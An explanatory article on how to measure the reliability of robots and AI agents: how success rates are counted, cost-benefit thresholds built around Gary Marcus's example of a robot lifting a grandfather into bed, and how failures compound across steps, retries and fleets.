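# Reliability of robots and AI systems outside their tested conditions

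## What reliability means for a robot or an AI system

In engineering, reliability is the ability of a machine or system to do what its users require, without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. This definition closely follows the wording of the international standards. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, adds that a reliability figure should always include the units of the period (calendar time, operating cycles, distance), and that the conditions include the surroundings, the stress on the machine and its maintenance. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies the same definition to AI systems.

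This definition is easy to apply to a water pump, which must move a set number of litres a minute, for a set number of hours, at a set temperature. It is harder to apply to a robot that clears dinner tables, because someone has to decide what counts as a cleared table, whether a second try counts as a failure, and which dining rooms fall within the stated conditions. Much of the confusion about how good robots are comes from figures reported without these details.

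### The factory cell and the home

Engineers get reliable work out of factory robots by fixing the conditions. In a car plant they bolt an arm to the floor, fence it off so that nobody can walk into its path, and deliver every part to the same spot at the same angle. Epoch AI, a research organisation that has reviewed what robots can do on concrete tasks, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Such an arm follows a script and has no need to work out what is in front of it. (Most industrial robots now in use either follow a script or have a person steering them, so Epoch AI leaves them out of its assessment of autonomous robots.)

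Some warehouse robots have a little more freedom. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks goods from storage, handles items as different as books and bags of sweets, but it works in a zone without people and signals for a human when it cannot manage an item. Epoch AI estimates that warehouse robots of this sort are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. The estimate is based on interviews with roboticists, so it is weaker evidence than a published count of failures would be.

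Homes and building sites are *unstructured environments*, places that nobody arranged for the machine and where layout, objects and people vary and change without notice. In a home, the owner may move the sofa or a child may leave a toy on the stairs. No engineer can fix the conditions in such places, so the most a maker can offer is a description of its *tested conditions*, the range of places, objects, people and events in which it measured the robot's performance. Agia (2026) argues in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, that good vision and planning are not enough in these environments, and that reliable physical contact with the world determines whether a robot can work by itself outside carefully engineered surroundings.

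### How a robot learns to clear a table

Developers cannot script a robot's movements in advance for a table whose contents differ every night, so they give the robot a *policy*. In robotics, a policy is a program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. It is now usually a trained neural network. Agia notes that the most convincing results so far have come from policies that imitate people.

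In *behaviour cloning*, a robot learns a task from human demonstrations. A person first performs the task by *teleoperation*, controlling the robot from a distance, for example with a pair of hand controllers. While the person picks up a plate, a computer records the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the person's commands many times a second. Repeated demonstrations produce a long list of situations, each paired with the movement the person chose. During training, a neural network receives a situation and outputs a movement, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to shrink the gap between that movement and the person's. After many rounds, the network's movements come close to the person's.

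In use, the policy repeatedly takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs a short sequence of movements. The arm carries out these movements, and the cameras supply new images. Training only reduces the difference between the robot's movements and a person's. It doesn't measure how often the robot clears a table or breaks a glass, so developers can learn how often the robot succeeds only by running it and recording the results.

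A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy built on a large pretrained model, typically one that has learned from images and text to answer questions about pictures. Developers train it further on robot demonstrations until it can turn camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" into movements. They hope that what the model learned from the internet will help the robot handle objects missing from its demonstrations, such as a gravy boat. Epoch AI reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from some kind of pretrained model. It also cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, in which a pretrained model with some further training matched or beat single-task policies on nearly all tasks. Developers still need demonstrations of the particular task to get the best performance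 on harder tasks, and Epoch AI judges that robots do not yet perform those tasks reliably enough for widespread commercial use.

### What a success rate counts

The usual measure of a policy is its *success rate*, the share of attempts at a task that the robot completes. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complain that papers often report this figure with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criteria for success.

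A robot clears a family's dinner table on 100 evenings. Its task is to carry everything to the kitchen counter. The log reads as follows:

| What happened | Evenings |
|---|---|
| Everything reached the counter at the first try, without help | 50 |
| Everything reached the counter after the robot fumbled something and tried again by itself | 30 |
| Everything reached the counter after a person stepped in | 9 |
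| The robot left one or two things on the table | 6 |
| The robot broke a glass or got stuck at the start | 5 |

For the same 100 evenings, a maker can truthfully report a success rate of 50% by counting only clean first tries, 80% by also counting retries, or 95% by also counting evenings when a person helped or the table was only nearly clear.

Which figure matters depends on the buyer. A family that wants to go out while the robot works needs the 80%, because on the nine evenings when someone stepped in, the table would not have been cleared if nobody had been home. Roboticists call it an *intervention* when a person stops, corrects or takes over from the machine, either in person or by teleoperation. A success rate reported without its interventions may describe the robot and its helper together. All 100 evenings took place in one dining room with one set of plates, so nobody can assume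 that any of the figures holds in another house.

People watching the same robot run can disagree about whether it succeeded. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The ice went in, but the robot then hesitated for a few seconds with the cup above the table, put it down and tipped it over. Two of the three called the run a failure and one called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down the success criterion beforehand in enough detail to settle such cases ("placed the cup back on the table without tipping it over"), and having someone other than its writer judge the runs.

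Partial completion matters just as much. In the same study, a two-armed robot had to flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One policy completed the whole task in only 4 of 23 runs (17%), but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. Nearly all the failures came when it had to lift the pancake afterwards. An engineer deciding what to fix needs to know that, although a diner would still be served in only about one run in six.

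A reliability score also depends on the conditions tested. Two policies for folding a T-shirt scored 72% and 80% over five starting set-ups. Both policies succeeded every time from three of those set-ups and mostly failed from another. If the team had tested only the three easy set-ups, both policies would have scored 100%.

Success can be ambiguous even in simulation, where a computer knows the exact position of every object. In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) checked simulated robots against precisely written requirements. One task was to put two mugs on two plates. The benchmark's own test required each mug's centre to be less than 30 mm horizontally from its plate's centre. The vision-language-action model π0.5 passed in 45 of 50 runs. In the other five, it missed the threshold by less than 4 mm, and both mugs were on their plates. Counting those five runs as successes, in line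 with the plain meaning of the instruction, would raise its score from 90% to 100%.

Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, had 47 successes on the same task, but this time the score was too high. The benchmark ends a run as soon as everything is in place. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let the robot continue for one more second, and the mugs stayed in place throughout that second in only 16 of the 47 runs. In one run the gripper had never let go of the mug and lifted it off again. The robot might have put some of those mugs back later, so the right score is between 16 and 47. A success rate can also leave out how roughly the robot worked. On a task that involved switching on a stove, π0.5 succeeded in all 50 runs, but in 47 of them its finger pressed the button with more than 140 newtons, a limit the study took from a technical specification for robots that work beside people.

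### Capability, reliability and robustness

A robot has a *capability* if it can do a task at all, even once. Demonstration videos are evidence of capability but of little else because, as Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, viewers may be watching the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet do. *Reliability* means doing the task nearly every time in the same conditions. *Robustness* means continuing to do it when the conditions change. NIST quotes a definition of robustness as maintaining a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances".

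The T-shirt robot shows the difference between the last two. On four of its starting set-ups, one of the policies had folded the shirt in 13 of 20 runs. Then somebody reorganised the laboratory. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran the same policy again from the same four set-ups, and it failed eight times out of eight. Eight runs is a small sample, but if the true success rate had still been 65%, eight straight failures would turn up by chance only about once in 4,000 tries. The policy was middling in reliability and had, as far as anyone could tell, no robustness at all to that particular change. (Engineers call a change of this kind distribution shift.)

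Software has the same problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks such as editing code or managing a database. The paper uses "reliability" as a broad term that includes robustness, but it measures robustness separately, as the success rate under altered conditions divided by the success rate under normal ones, capped at 1. By that measure, the T-shirt policy scores 0 after the reorganisation.

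One way to measure consistency is to run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Two agents that each succeed half the time can get very different scores. If one always completes the same half of its tasks and fails the rest, *p* is 1 or 0 for every task and the agent scores 1. If the other has an even chance on every task, *p* is close to one half for each and the score is close to 0. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but can't do this with the second.

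Across 15 models and two sets of test tasks, the Princeton group found that gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also stress that a system of modest ability can be highly reliable within its limits, as the welding arm in its cage is.

### Nines and the time between failures

Engineers measure high success rates in *nines*. A rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. In general, a success rate *p* equals −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so the table-clearing robot has 1.3 nines by the generous count (95%) and 0.3 by the strict one (50%). The scale is useful because percentages near 100 look alike, even though a robot at 99% fails ten times as often as one at 99.9%.

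A failure rate per attempt is awkward for machines that run for long stretches, so engineers use the *mean time between failures*, the average operating time from one failure to the next. Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015) reserves the term for things that people can repair. Suppose the table-clearing robot reaches two nines and needs 15 minutes per table. It then fails about once in 100 tables, or once in 25 hours of operation. For a family that eats together every evening, that is roughly once in 100 days. These figures all describe the same robot, so a reliability figure needs a unit. A machine can also fail well before its mean time between failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, it has only about a 37% chance of running that long without one.

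### Failures that cannot be undone

Measuring reliability in nines or hours treats every failure alike. But a robot that drops a fork can pick it up again, while one that breaks a glass can't unbreak it. An *irreversible failure* is one that the machine cannot undo by trying again. A task may offer many chances for such failures. Epoch AI singles out cooking, where many mistakes can't be undone because of the timing. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for a related reason. An average would make an agent look fine even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

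How a machine behaves after a failure matters as much as how often it fails. A *safe state* is a condition that the machine can enter and hold without harming anyone when it cannot continue operating. For road vehicles, CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025) uses a car-safety standard's definition, which is an operating mode after a failure that carries no unreasonable level of risk. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017) defines a machine as *fail-safe* if it can enter or remain in a safe state after a failure.

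The welding arm has an easy safe state because it can stop where it is and the fence keeps everyone away. But if a robot is carrying a tray of glasses, cutting the power to its arms may make it drop the tray. IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, states that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process. The robot must keep holding the tray until it can set it down or a person takes it. A robot that has lifted someone halfway out of a chair must also keep holding on, and a success rate of 90% is unacceptable for that job because a failure could injure the person.

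## The argument about lifting a grandfather into bed

The lifting example comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist who has founded two AI companies and has long criticised the methods most of the field uses. He arrived at it in stages. In a 2016 interview, which he quoted in a 2022 essay, he said that mistakes by a robot at home are unacceptable, and that nobody would want it to put the cat in the dishwasher "even once". MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017), a write-up of a seminar he gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that November, reports his view that 80% accuracy might be enough for advertising or recommendation engines, but not for medical diagnosis or self-driving vehicles.

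Marcus made the argument in 2019 as a guest on the podcast Voices in AI. He contrasted a system that is 80% correct at recommending books with one that is 80% correct at driving a car or looking after a grandfather. He then imagined an eldercare robot that lifts the grandfather into bed correctly 90% of the time, and rejected it: "You can't drop grandpa one time out of ten."

Marcus was talking about *Rebooting AI* (2019), a book he had just written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In it, they call the problem the "robustness gap". Marcus explained the term on another podcast, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 25*, saying that many AI systems work only 60% or 70% of the time. That is fine for book recommendations, because a reader who dislikes the book has wasted only a little money, but a driverless car that crashed on one trip in ten would be a disaster.

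Marcus has repeated the contrast with different numbers. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he put the cost of the unwanted book at $25 or less. His 2022 essay was about PaLM-SayCan, a Google robot that used a language model to work out that someone who said "I'm hungry" wanted a snack. The robot succeeded about 75% of the time at best, and Marcus asked readers to imagine it trying to lift grandpa into bed and succeeding three times out of four.

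The 80% and 90% are illustrations and the 75% comes from a robot that fetched snacks, so the argument is about what would follow if a robot that lifts people had such a success rate. The argument also applies when nobody gets hurt. Toyota Research Institute (2019) raised the same difficulty by asking how an owner would feel about a robot that loads the dishwasher and breaks a dish once a week.

### The argument in steps

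Marcus makes the argument in conversation and leaves some of its steps unspoken. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Whether a machine is worth using for a task depends on what its successes bring and what its failures cost, as well as on how often it succeeds.
2. A program that recommends the wrong book costs the reader the price of the book at most.
3. A robot that drops someone may injure or kill that person, and nobody can undo the harm.
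4. A robot that lifts people correctly 90% of the time drops them 10% of the time.
5. Nine good lifts do not make up for one drop.
6. So a 90% success rate can be ample for recommending books and far too low for lifting people.

The argument is valid, and few people would dispute what it assumes about books and broken bones. Its weak point is step 4. A lift can go wrong without a drop, for instance if the robot stops before raising the person. The claim that nine good lifts do not make up for one drop is a value judgement, and a little algebra shows how strong that judgement must be for the argument to succeed.

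### The success rate at which a machine becomes worth using

Suppose a success brings a benefit *B*, a failure costs *C*, and the machine succeeds with probability *p*. Over many attempts, the average value of an attempt is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

If the alternative is to leave the task undone, which has a value of zero, the machine is worth using only when this average is positive. That means *pB* must exceed (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so

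*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Only the ratio of cost to benefit matters, so *B* can be 1 throughout.

| Task | Benefit of a success | Cost of a failure | Success rate needed | Average value per attempt at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a book | 1 | 0.1 | 9.1% | +0.89 |
| A chore in which failures break things | 1 | 10 | 90.9% | −0.1 |
| Lifting a person | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% | −99.1 |
| Lifting a person, if a drop is ten times worse | 1 | 10,000 | 99.99% | −999.1 |

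A book recommender that is wrong nine times in ten is still just about worth having, but a lifting robot that succeeds 90% of the time does a lot of harm on average.

The values of *C* in the table are assumptions. Setting *C* at 1,000 means that one drop cancels out a thousand good lifts, or nearly three years of bedtimes. Anyone who thinks a broken hip is worse than that can use a larger number, and each tenfold increase adds about one nine to the required reliability. But the conclusion about the 90% robot doesn't depend on the exact value. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time breaks even when a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, and one that succeeds 80% of the time breaks even at four times. Almost anyone would consider the harm from a drop far greater than the good of nine successful lifts.

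The formula uses averages, so it suits a care home that performs thousands of lifts better than it suits a family with one grandfather. A cautious family may reasonably want more than the threshold. The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person, but in practice a care home may save on wages while the resident is the one who falls.

### A carer instead of no help

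So far the alternative to the robot has been no lift at all. Most people who need lifting into bed already have someone to do it, so a buyer has to compare the robot with that carer. If the carer succeeds with probability *h*, and replacing the carer saves an amount *S* per lift in wages and strained backs, the robot comes out ahead only when

*p* > *h* − *S* / (*B* + *C*).

Even if the saving *S* is as large as the whole benefit of the lift, with *B* at 1 and *C* at 1,000 the robot's success rate can be at most a tenth of a percentage point below the carer's.

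There are few good figures on how often people fail when lifting someone, because most records include the accidents but not the lifts that went well. *EMS Stretcher “Misadventures” in a Large, Urban EMS System* (Goodloe, Crowder and colleagues, 2012) includes both. It covers a year of reports from the ambulance service of Oklahoma City and Tulsa, which required its crews to report every stretcher mishap, however minor. The crews carried 129,110 patients and reported 23 mishaps, or about one in 5,600, which is a success rate of 99.98%. (The paper prints two different rates, neither of which matches its own counts.) The stretcher or the patient dropped in several of the mishaps, but no patient was hurt. Four crew members had minor knee or back injuries.

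A robot that failed one time in ten would fail about 560 times as often as these crews. If *h* is the crews' success rate and the generous saving stays the same, the robot needs to succeed about 99.9% of the time, or 99.97% if a drop costs 10,000. The comparison is rough because the crews had formal training on a single model of stretcher, which is an easier job than getting a stiff and frightened man out of an armchair, and because the count relies on crews reporting their own mistakes. A tired relative working alone at night probably does worse than the crews, but it would be surprising if the relative failed one time in ten.

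Many carers use a hoist, a frame or ceiling track with a motor or hand pump that raises the person in a fabric sling. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, says hoists reduce the risk of injury to patients and carers when used properly, but warns that falls from them have caused head injuries, fractures and deaths. NHS England issued an alert about such falls in October 2015. It searched one national database for 2011 to 2014 and found 15 people harmed by falls from hoists, of whom one died and three were severely injured. The medicines and devices regulator had received 78 reports over the same years, including three deaths and nine severe injuries, though some of these may be the same cases as those in the database. These counts cannot give a failure rate because nobody recorded how many times carers used a hoist in those years.

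They are more informative about causes. The problems NHS England lists are mostly human ones, such as slings of the wrong size, wrongly fitted straps, and too few carers for the lift. In the case the alert describes, a member of staff working alone hoisted a patient, who fell out of the sling, broke both ankles, and later died. A robot might well do better on some of these points, since it could be designed not to start without the right sling, but it would also introduce new kinds of failure.

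A carer's presence doesn't guarantee that a fall will be prevented either. *Falls in a single brain rehabilitation center*, a review of three years of records, found only ten falls, five of them with a caregiver present. The study suggests several reasons, including wandering attention and the risk that a patient who falls towards a carer may bring the carer down too. Advice on whether caregivers should try to help a falling patient was unsettled, so *Should Caregivers Attempt to Assist Falling Patients?* (Bulat, Friedman and colleagues, 2020) examined 195 accounts of falls at a US veterans' hospital in which someone had tried to help.

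For some people the realistic alternative is to get up alone. *Risk Factors for Falls in Hospital In-Patients* covered 185 falls. About two-thirds of the patients who fell had no help, and 48 of the falls happened as the patient got up from a bed, chair or wheelchair. Only two happened while staff were moving the patient. If a man will otherwise try to get into bed alone at night, *h* is much lower, and a robot that is less safe than a trained carer might still make him safer. Of the patients who fell in the same study, 46% had minor injuries, 12% had moderate ones, and 4% were severely injured or died.

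Manual lifting also injures carers. *Time Efficiency and Ergonomic Assessment of a Robotic Wheelchair Transfer System* cites US labour statistics in which caregivers have the highest rate of non-fatal injuries at work, above construction workers. *Caregiving activities causing occupational low back pain in Japanese social welfare facilities* counted 1,086 cases of back pain from moving people in care facilities, and 58% of them came from transfers between bed and wheelchair. These injuries belong in *S*, and they are a good reason to want a lifting robot, but not one that succeeds only 90% of the time. If a drop counts as a loss of 1,000, the saving per lift would have to be worth about a hundred times the lift itself before such a robot could replace a carer who almost never fails.

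### Stops that hurt nobody

Some defenders of robots answer Marcus by pointing out that people fail too. They are right, and the formula allows for this by including the carer's success rate. Marcus himself accepts the comparison with people. On The Jim Rutt Show, he compared roughly one death per 100 million miles for human drivers with about one occasion per 10,000 miles when a person had to help the best driverless cars. These figures measure different things, because a car that needs help may only have stopped at the side of the road.

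The grandfather example has the same flaw, because it counts every failed lift as a drop. Suppose instead that in most failures the robot can't get a good grip, so it stops and leaves the man in his chair until someone comes. If the harm from this is 1, the harm from a drop is still 1,000, and only one failure in 100 is a drop, then the average harm per failure is about 11. The success rate needed (with no carer as the alternative) falls from 99.9% to about 92%. This objection is serious, because a robot not much better than the one Marcus rejected would pass.

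It would still drop someone about once in 1,250 lifts, which is more than four times the rate at which the ambulance crews had mishaps of any kind. The result also depends entirely on assuming that 99 failures in 100 are harmless, and reports about existing hoists give some reason to doubt that. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database has 3,131 device reports since the start of 2021 for patient lifts that do not run on mains power. In 2,017 of them, or 64%, the patient showed no signs of harm, but 480 mention a fall and 180 a broken bone. (One report can list several problems, so these figures overlap.) People seldom report a hoist that merely fails to start, so the true share of harmless failures is probably higher than 64%, but nobody can tell from these reports how much higher.

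The kind of fault also matters. A flat battery before the lift begins is a nuisance, but on one overhead hoist the straps could fail to lock onto the carriage, and the motor or the patient could fall. Medical Design Sourcing reports that the maker, Hillrom, recalled 11,600 of these hoists after 34 complaints, with reports of 22 serious injuries and two deaths. Engineers can design machines that mostly fail harmlessly, but a buyer can't tell from a success rate whether they have. For lifting, the maker would have to report drops separately so that the buyer could compare the drop rate with a carer's.

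### Supervision and its price

A carer who stands beside the robot, ready to step in, can also lower the success rate the robot needs. If the carer prevents nine in ten drops, the expected harm from a failure falls from 1,000 to about 100, and the required success rate falls from 99.9% to 99%. If the carer prevents 99 in 100, the required rate falls to about 91%.

But supervision takes up the carer's time, and the robot was supposed to be useful largely because it saved that time. An old post on Age in Place Tech, a blog about technology for older people, made this point about a $78,000 Japanese robot that knelt to lift people off the floor. A nursing home worker had observed that nobody could let it lift unsupervised, because it could not judge the condition of the person on the floor, and the blogger concluded that it would save no labour yet. In the formula, supervision reduces *B* as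 well as *C*. If the carer prevents nine drops in ten but the robot's benefit falls to a fifth, the success rate needed rises back to 99.8%.

That calculation underrates the robot where it saves the carer's back, or lets one carer do a job that used to take two. Some tasks also need a person involved anyway. Harry Asada's laboratory at MIT built Handle Anywhere, a robot arm on a mobile base that offers an older person a handlebar to hold while standing up. Asada told MIT Better World that "a human must be in the loop", because a robot that walked up to someone and yanked their arms would be terrifying. The robot waits for the person to lean forward before lifting. The person being helped does some of the supervising, unpaid, but a man who cannot lean forward or say that something hurts can't do this.

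Another way to lower the required success rate is to raise the benefit. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American suggests that a home robot might become so valuable that society would tolerate its dangers, as it does with cars and bicycles. If a lift brought ten times the benefit, the required success rate would drop to 99%. But a robot's lifts don't become more valuable because it also cooks and does the laundry. Its owner could use it for those chores and still have a carer do the lifting. Each task therefore has to justify its own risks, unless the owner must accept all of the robot's tasks or none.

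What makers are trying to sell for older people's homes fits this reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several makers are designing robots for companionship, and describes a university laboratory that is testing robots to help people with dementia. A dull conversation costs little. (Such robots are also much easier to build than ones that can carry an adult, so the low cost of failure may not be the main reason.)

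### Unequal costs and the limits of deep learning

Marcus uses the grandfather example to support two claims, often together. The first is that a success rate high enough for tasks where mistakes are minor is not high enough for tasks where they are serious. That claim is sound if drops are counted separately from harmless stops. The second is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, will not produce systems reliable enough for tasks where mistakes are serious. On Voices in AI, he said that driverless cars might work on a specific route in particular weather, but that cars able to go anywhere were unlikely to be reliable enough because their systems represent the world too superficially. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, he and Davis described deep learning as "inherently limited" and called for programs with built-in knowledge of time,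 space and causality.

The claim about deep learning does not follow from the claim about the harm of failure. The threshold depends on the success rate, the benefit of success and the harm of failure, but not on how the machine was built. A robot with hand-written rules that dropped one person in ten would be as useless as a neural network that did the same, and a neural network that dropped one person in 100,000 would meet the threshold. Only measured failure rates can show whether anyone can build such a network.

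Marcus made the one real connection between the two claims in the 2016 interview. Where mistakes can do serious damage, a robot can't use a learning method that requires making millions of them. This counts against trial and error in people's homes, but much less against learning from human demonstrations or in simulation, where the person being lifted can be a dummy or simulated. His other main reason is that neural networks cope badly with situations unlike those in their training data. That claim isn't specific to lifting people, and it has to be judged on evidence about how the networks perform when conditions change.

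Progress since then counts against a strong version of the pessimistic claim. Marcus and Davis finished their text in January 2019, before the vision-language-action models that now control many robots, and in 2022 Marcus could still write that driverless cars existed only in very limited experimental tests. The roboticist in Scientific American says they could first buy a ride from Waymo, the robotaxi company, in 2024. Epoch AI estimates the reliability of warehouse picking robots at above 99%. But those robots work in prepared places, and Marcus had allowed that driverless cars might succeed on limited routes. Neither case is close to carrying a frail man across a bedroom that the robot has never seen, and Marcus may yet be right to be pessimistic about that task.

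Marcus and Davis told InfoQ that they expected household robots for the aged and disabled in the long term. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who founded Robust.AI with Marcus and others, offers a rough timetable in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025). He says a robot technology needs more than ten years of steady improvement after its first laboratory demonstrations before it works 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine. Brooks has spent decades selling robots, but he gives no data set to support this rule of thumb. By this rule, a lifting robot would need more than twenty years after its first laboratory demonstrations to work 99.99% of the time.

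## How small failure rates add up over steps, days and machines

A robot that puts someone to bed every night makes 365 lifts a year. Multiplying that by the failure rate gives the expected number of failures, which is about 36 a year at a 90% success rate and about one every 27 years at 99.99%. A maker or a health service has to add up the expected failures of all the robots in use, while a family needs to know only about its own robot.

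| Success rate | Failures a year, one robot | Chance of at least one failure in the year | Failures a year, 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36.5 | almost 100% | 365,000 |
| 99% | 3.65 | 97% | 36,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 31% | 3,650 |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 4% | 365 |

Even if each robot has a 99.99% chance (four nines) of getting through a day without failing, a fleet of 10,000 will average one failure a day. For the whole fleet to average less than one failure a year, each robot's daily failure rate would have to be below one in 3.65 million, which is between six and seven nines.

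A large number of failures doesn't prove that robots are worse than people. Ambulance crews in Oklahoma City and Tulsa had about one stretcher mishap per 5,600 patients, and at that rate 3.65 million lifts would produce about 650 mishaps.

Howe and Liu suggested in Science Robotics in December 2025 that one dropped item in 10,000 may be acceptable. A robot that clears 20 items from a table every evening would then drop one about once in 500 days, which most families could accept. Ten thousand such robots would drop 7,300 items a year, mostly plates and forks. The same 99.99% success rate is much harder to accept when a robot is carrying a person, because the success rate a task needs depends on how much harm a failure does.

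### Twenty steps in a chore

Lifts on different nights are separate jobs, and a failure on Monday does not spoil Tuesday's lift. The steps of a single chore are different, because the robot has to get all of them right. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing all *n* steps is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*.

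| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

When failures are rare, the chance that a robot fails a chore is roughly the number of steps times the failure rate per step. For 20 steps with a 1% failure rate each, this estimate gives 20%, while the exact figure is 18%. To complete a 20-step chore 99% of the time, the robot must succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

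The meaning of a published success rate therefore depends on what counts as one attempt. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist announced GEN-1, a model that it says has reached "production-level success rates", and Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) gives the claimed rate as 99%. If that is the rate for folding a whole box, it already includes failures at every grasp and crease, but a sequence of 20 such tasks would fail nearly one time in five.

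The steps in a real chore also affect one another. The easiest way for a robot to pick up a mug may be by the rim, but that grip may leave it unable to set the mug upside down in a rack. Agia therefore treats a long task as a sequence of behaviours and looks for the movements most likely to make the whole sequence succeed.

### Noticing a failed step and trying again

The multiplication assumes that one failed step ruins the chore, but a robot that misses a fork can usually reach for it again. Suppose it notices a share *d* of its failed steps and gets one more try at each of those, with the same chance of success as before. Its success rate per step becomes

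*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*.

The first term is the chance that a step succeeds on the first try, and the second is the chance that it fails, the robot notices, and a retry succeeds. With *p* at 95% and *d* at 90%, the chance of completing a step is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 99.3%. Over 20 steps, retrying raises the success rate from 36% to 86%, although the robot is no better at any single movement.

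Most of that gain depends on noticing the failures. If the robot notices only half of them, the chore succeeds 59% of the time, and if it notices all of them, 95%. Extra tries can't make up for poor detection. A robot that notices 90% of its failures and may try as often as it likes still completes only 90% of chores, because the failures it misses stay where they are. (How a robot can tell that something has gone wrong is a subject of its own.)

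Retries are most useful when failures come early and do no damage. The prototype in *A soft cable loop based gripper for robotic automation of chemistry* moved small glass vials for about four and a half hours, at roughly eight seconds each, or about 2,000 moves. It failed in 0.8% of them, always while trying to grasp a vial, and lost none in transit. The gripper kept hold of its vial even during a simulated power cut, because friction held the cable in place. If the robot detected every missed grasp and tried once more with the same odds, the failure rate would fall to about one in 15,600.

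### When a second try comes too late

Retrying a step can't undo damage such as a broken glass. Suppose one failed step in five breaks something, and the robot can notice and repeat the others as before. It then completes 73% of its chores instead of 86%. If it always carries on to the last step, it breaks at least one thing in about 18% of chores without retries and about 19% with them, because each retry is another chance to break something.

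Both kinds of failure occurred in tests of a robot arm that brings a cup to a person's mouth. *Visual Sensor Fusion Based Autonomous Robotic System for Assistive Drinking* reports 430 successes in 432 runs, or 99.5%. In one failure, the cameras lost track of the user, and the arm returned to its starting position, from which it could try again. In the other, the user had tilted their head back slightly. The cup touched their chin, and the arm kept moving and pushed them backwards. The success rate counts both failures equally, but a retry would help only with the first. Someone who took ten drinks a day from this arm could expect a failure about every three weeks. Two failures are too few to tell which kind would be more common.

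A robot lifting a person from a chair can refit a badly placed strap repeatedly while the person is still seated. Once the person is in the air, the robot can no longer start over, so keeping the drop rate low depends on a reliable lift or on something that catches the person.

### Failures that share a cause

The formula *pⁿ* treats failures as *independent*, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Real failures often share a cause, which can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic.

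Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives too pessimistic a result when failures bunch together. Suppose a robot clears the table each evening, a 20-step chore, and its camera is dirty on one evening in 20. Every step fails on that evening, and every step works on the other 19. The average success rate per step is 95%, and multiplying that rate over 20 steps gives a 36% chance of finishing the chore, but the robot clears the table on 95% of evenings.

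The formula is too optimistic when engineers measure each step from a tidy starting position. In the chore itself, each step starts from wherever the last one ended, perhaps with a stack of plates slightly crooked. If this lowers the success rate per step from 99% to 97%, the chore falls from 82% to 54%. (Robots that learn by imitation are especially prone to this, since small errors take them away from the situations in their demonstrations.)

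Retries also help less when the same cause affects both attempts. A robot that can't see a clear glass against a white tablecloth will probably miss it the second time too. If half of all failures have a lasting cause like this, the 95% robot that notices 90% of its failures completes 56% of its chores instead of 86%.

Across a fleet, a shared cause changes the timing of failures but not their average number. If 10,000 lifting robots have four nines of daily reliability and fail independently, they drop about one person a day in total. Suppose instead that they all run the same software, and a fault in it makes every robot fail on the same night, once in 10,000 nights. The long-run average is still 365 drops a year, but 10,000 happen in one night, after decades in which the maker's records show none. No hospital system could cope with that many at once.

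### Software that succeeds once but not every time

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, have the same problem, and it is easier to study in them because researchers can restart a test from exactly the same position. Researchers measure both *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt and its failures are independent, its pass@10 is almost 100% and its pass^10 is 35%. Pass@10 is the useful figure for a programmer who can pick the best of ten drafts, and pass^10 for a shop that lets the agent handle the same kind of refund for ten customers.

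*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual way to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If *y* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *y* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. For an agent that succeeded in five of six runs, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain only successes, so its estimated pass^4 is one third. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

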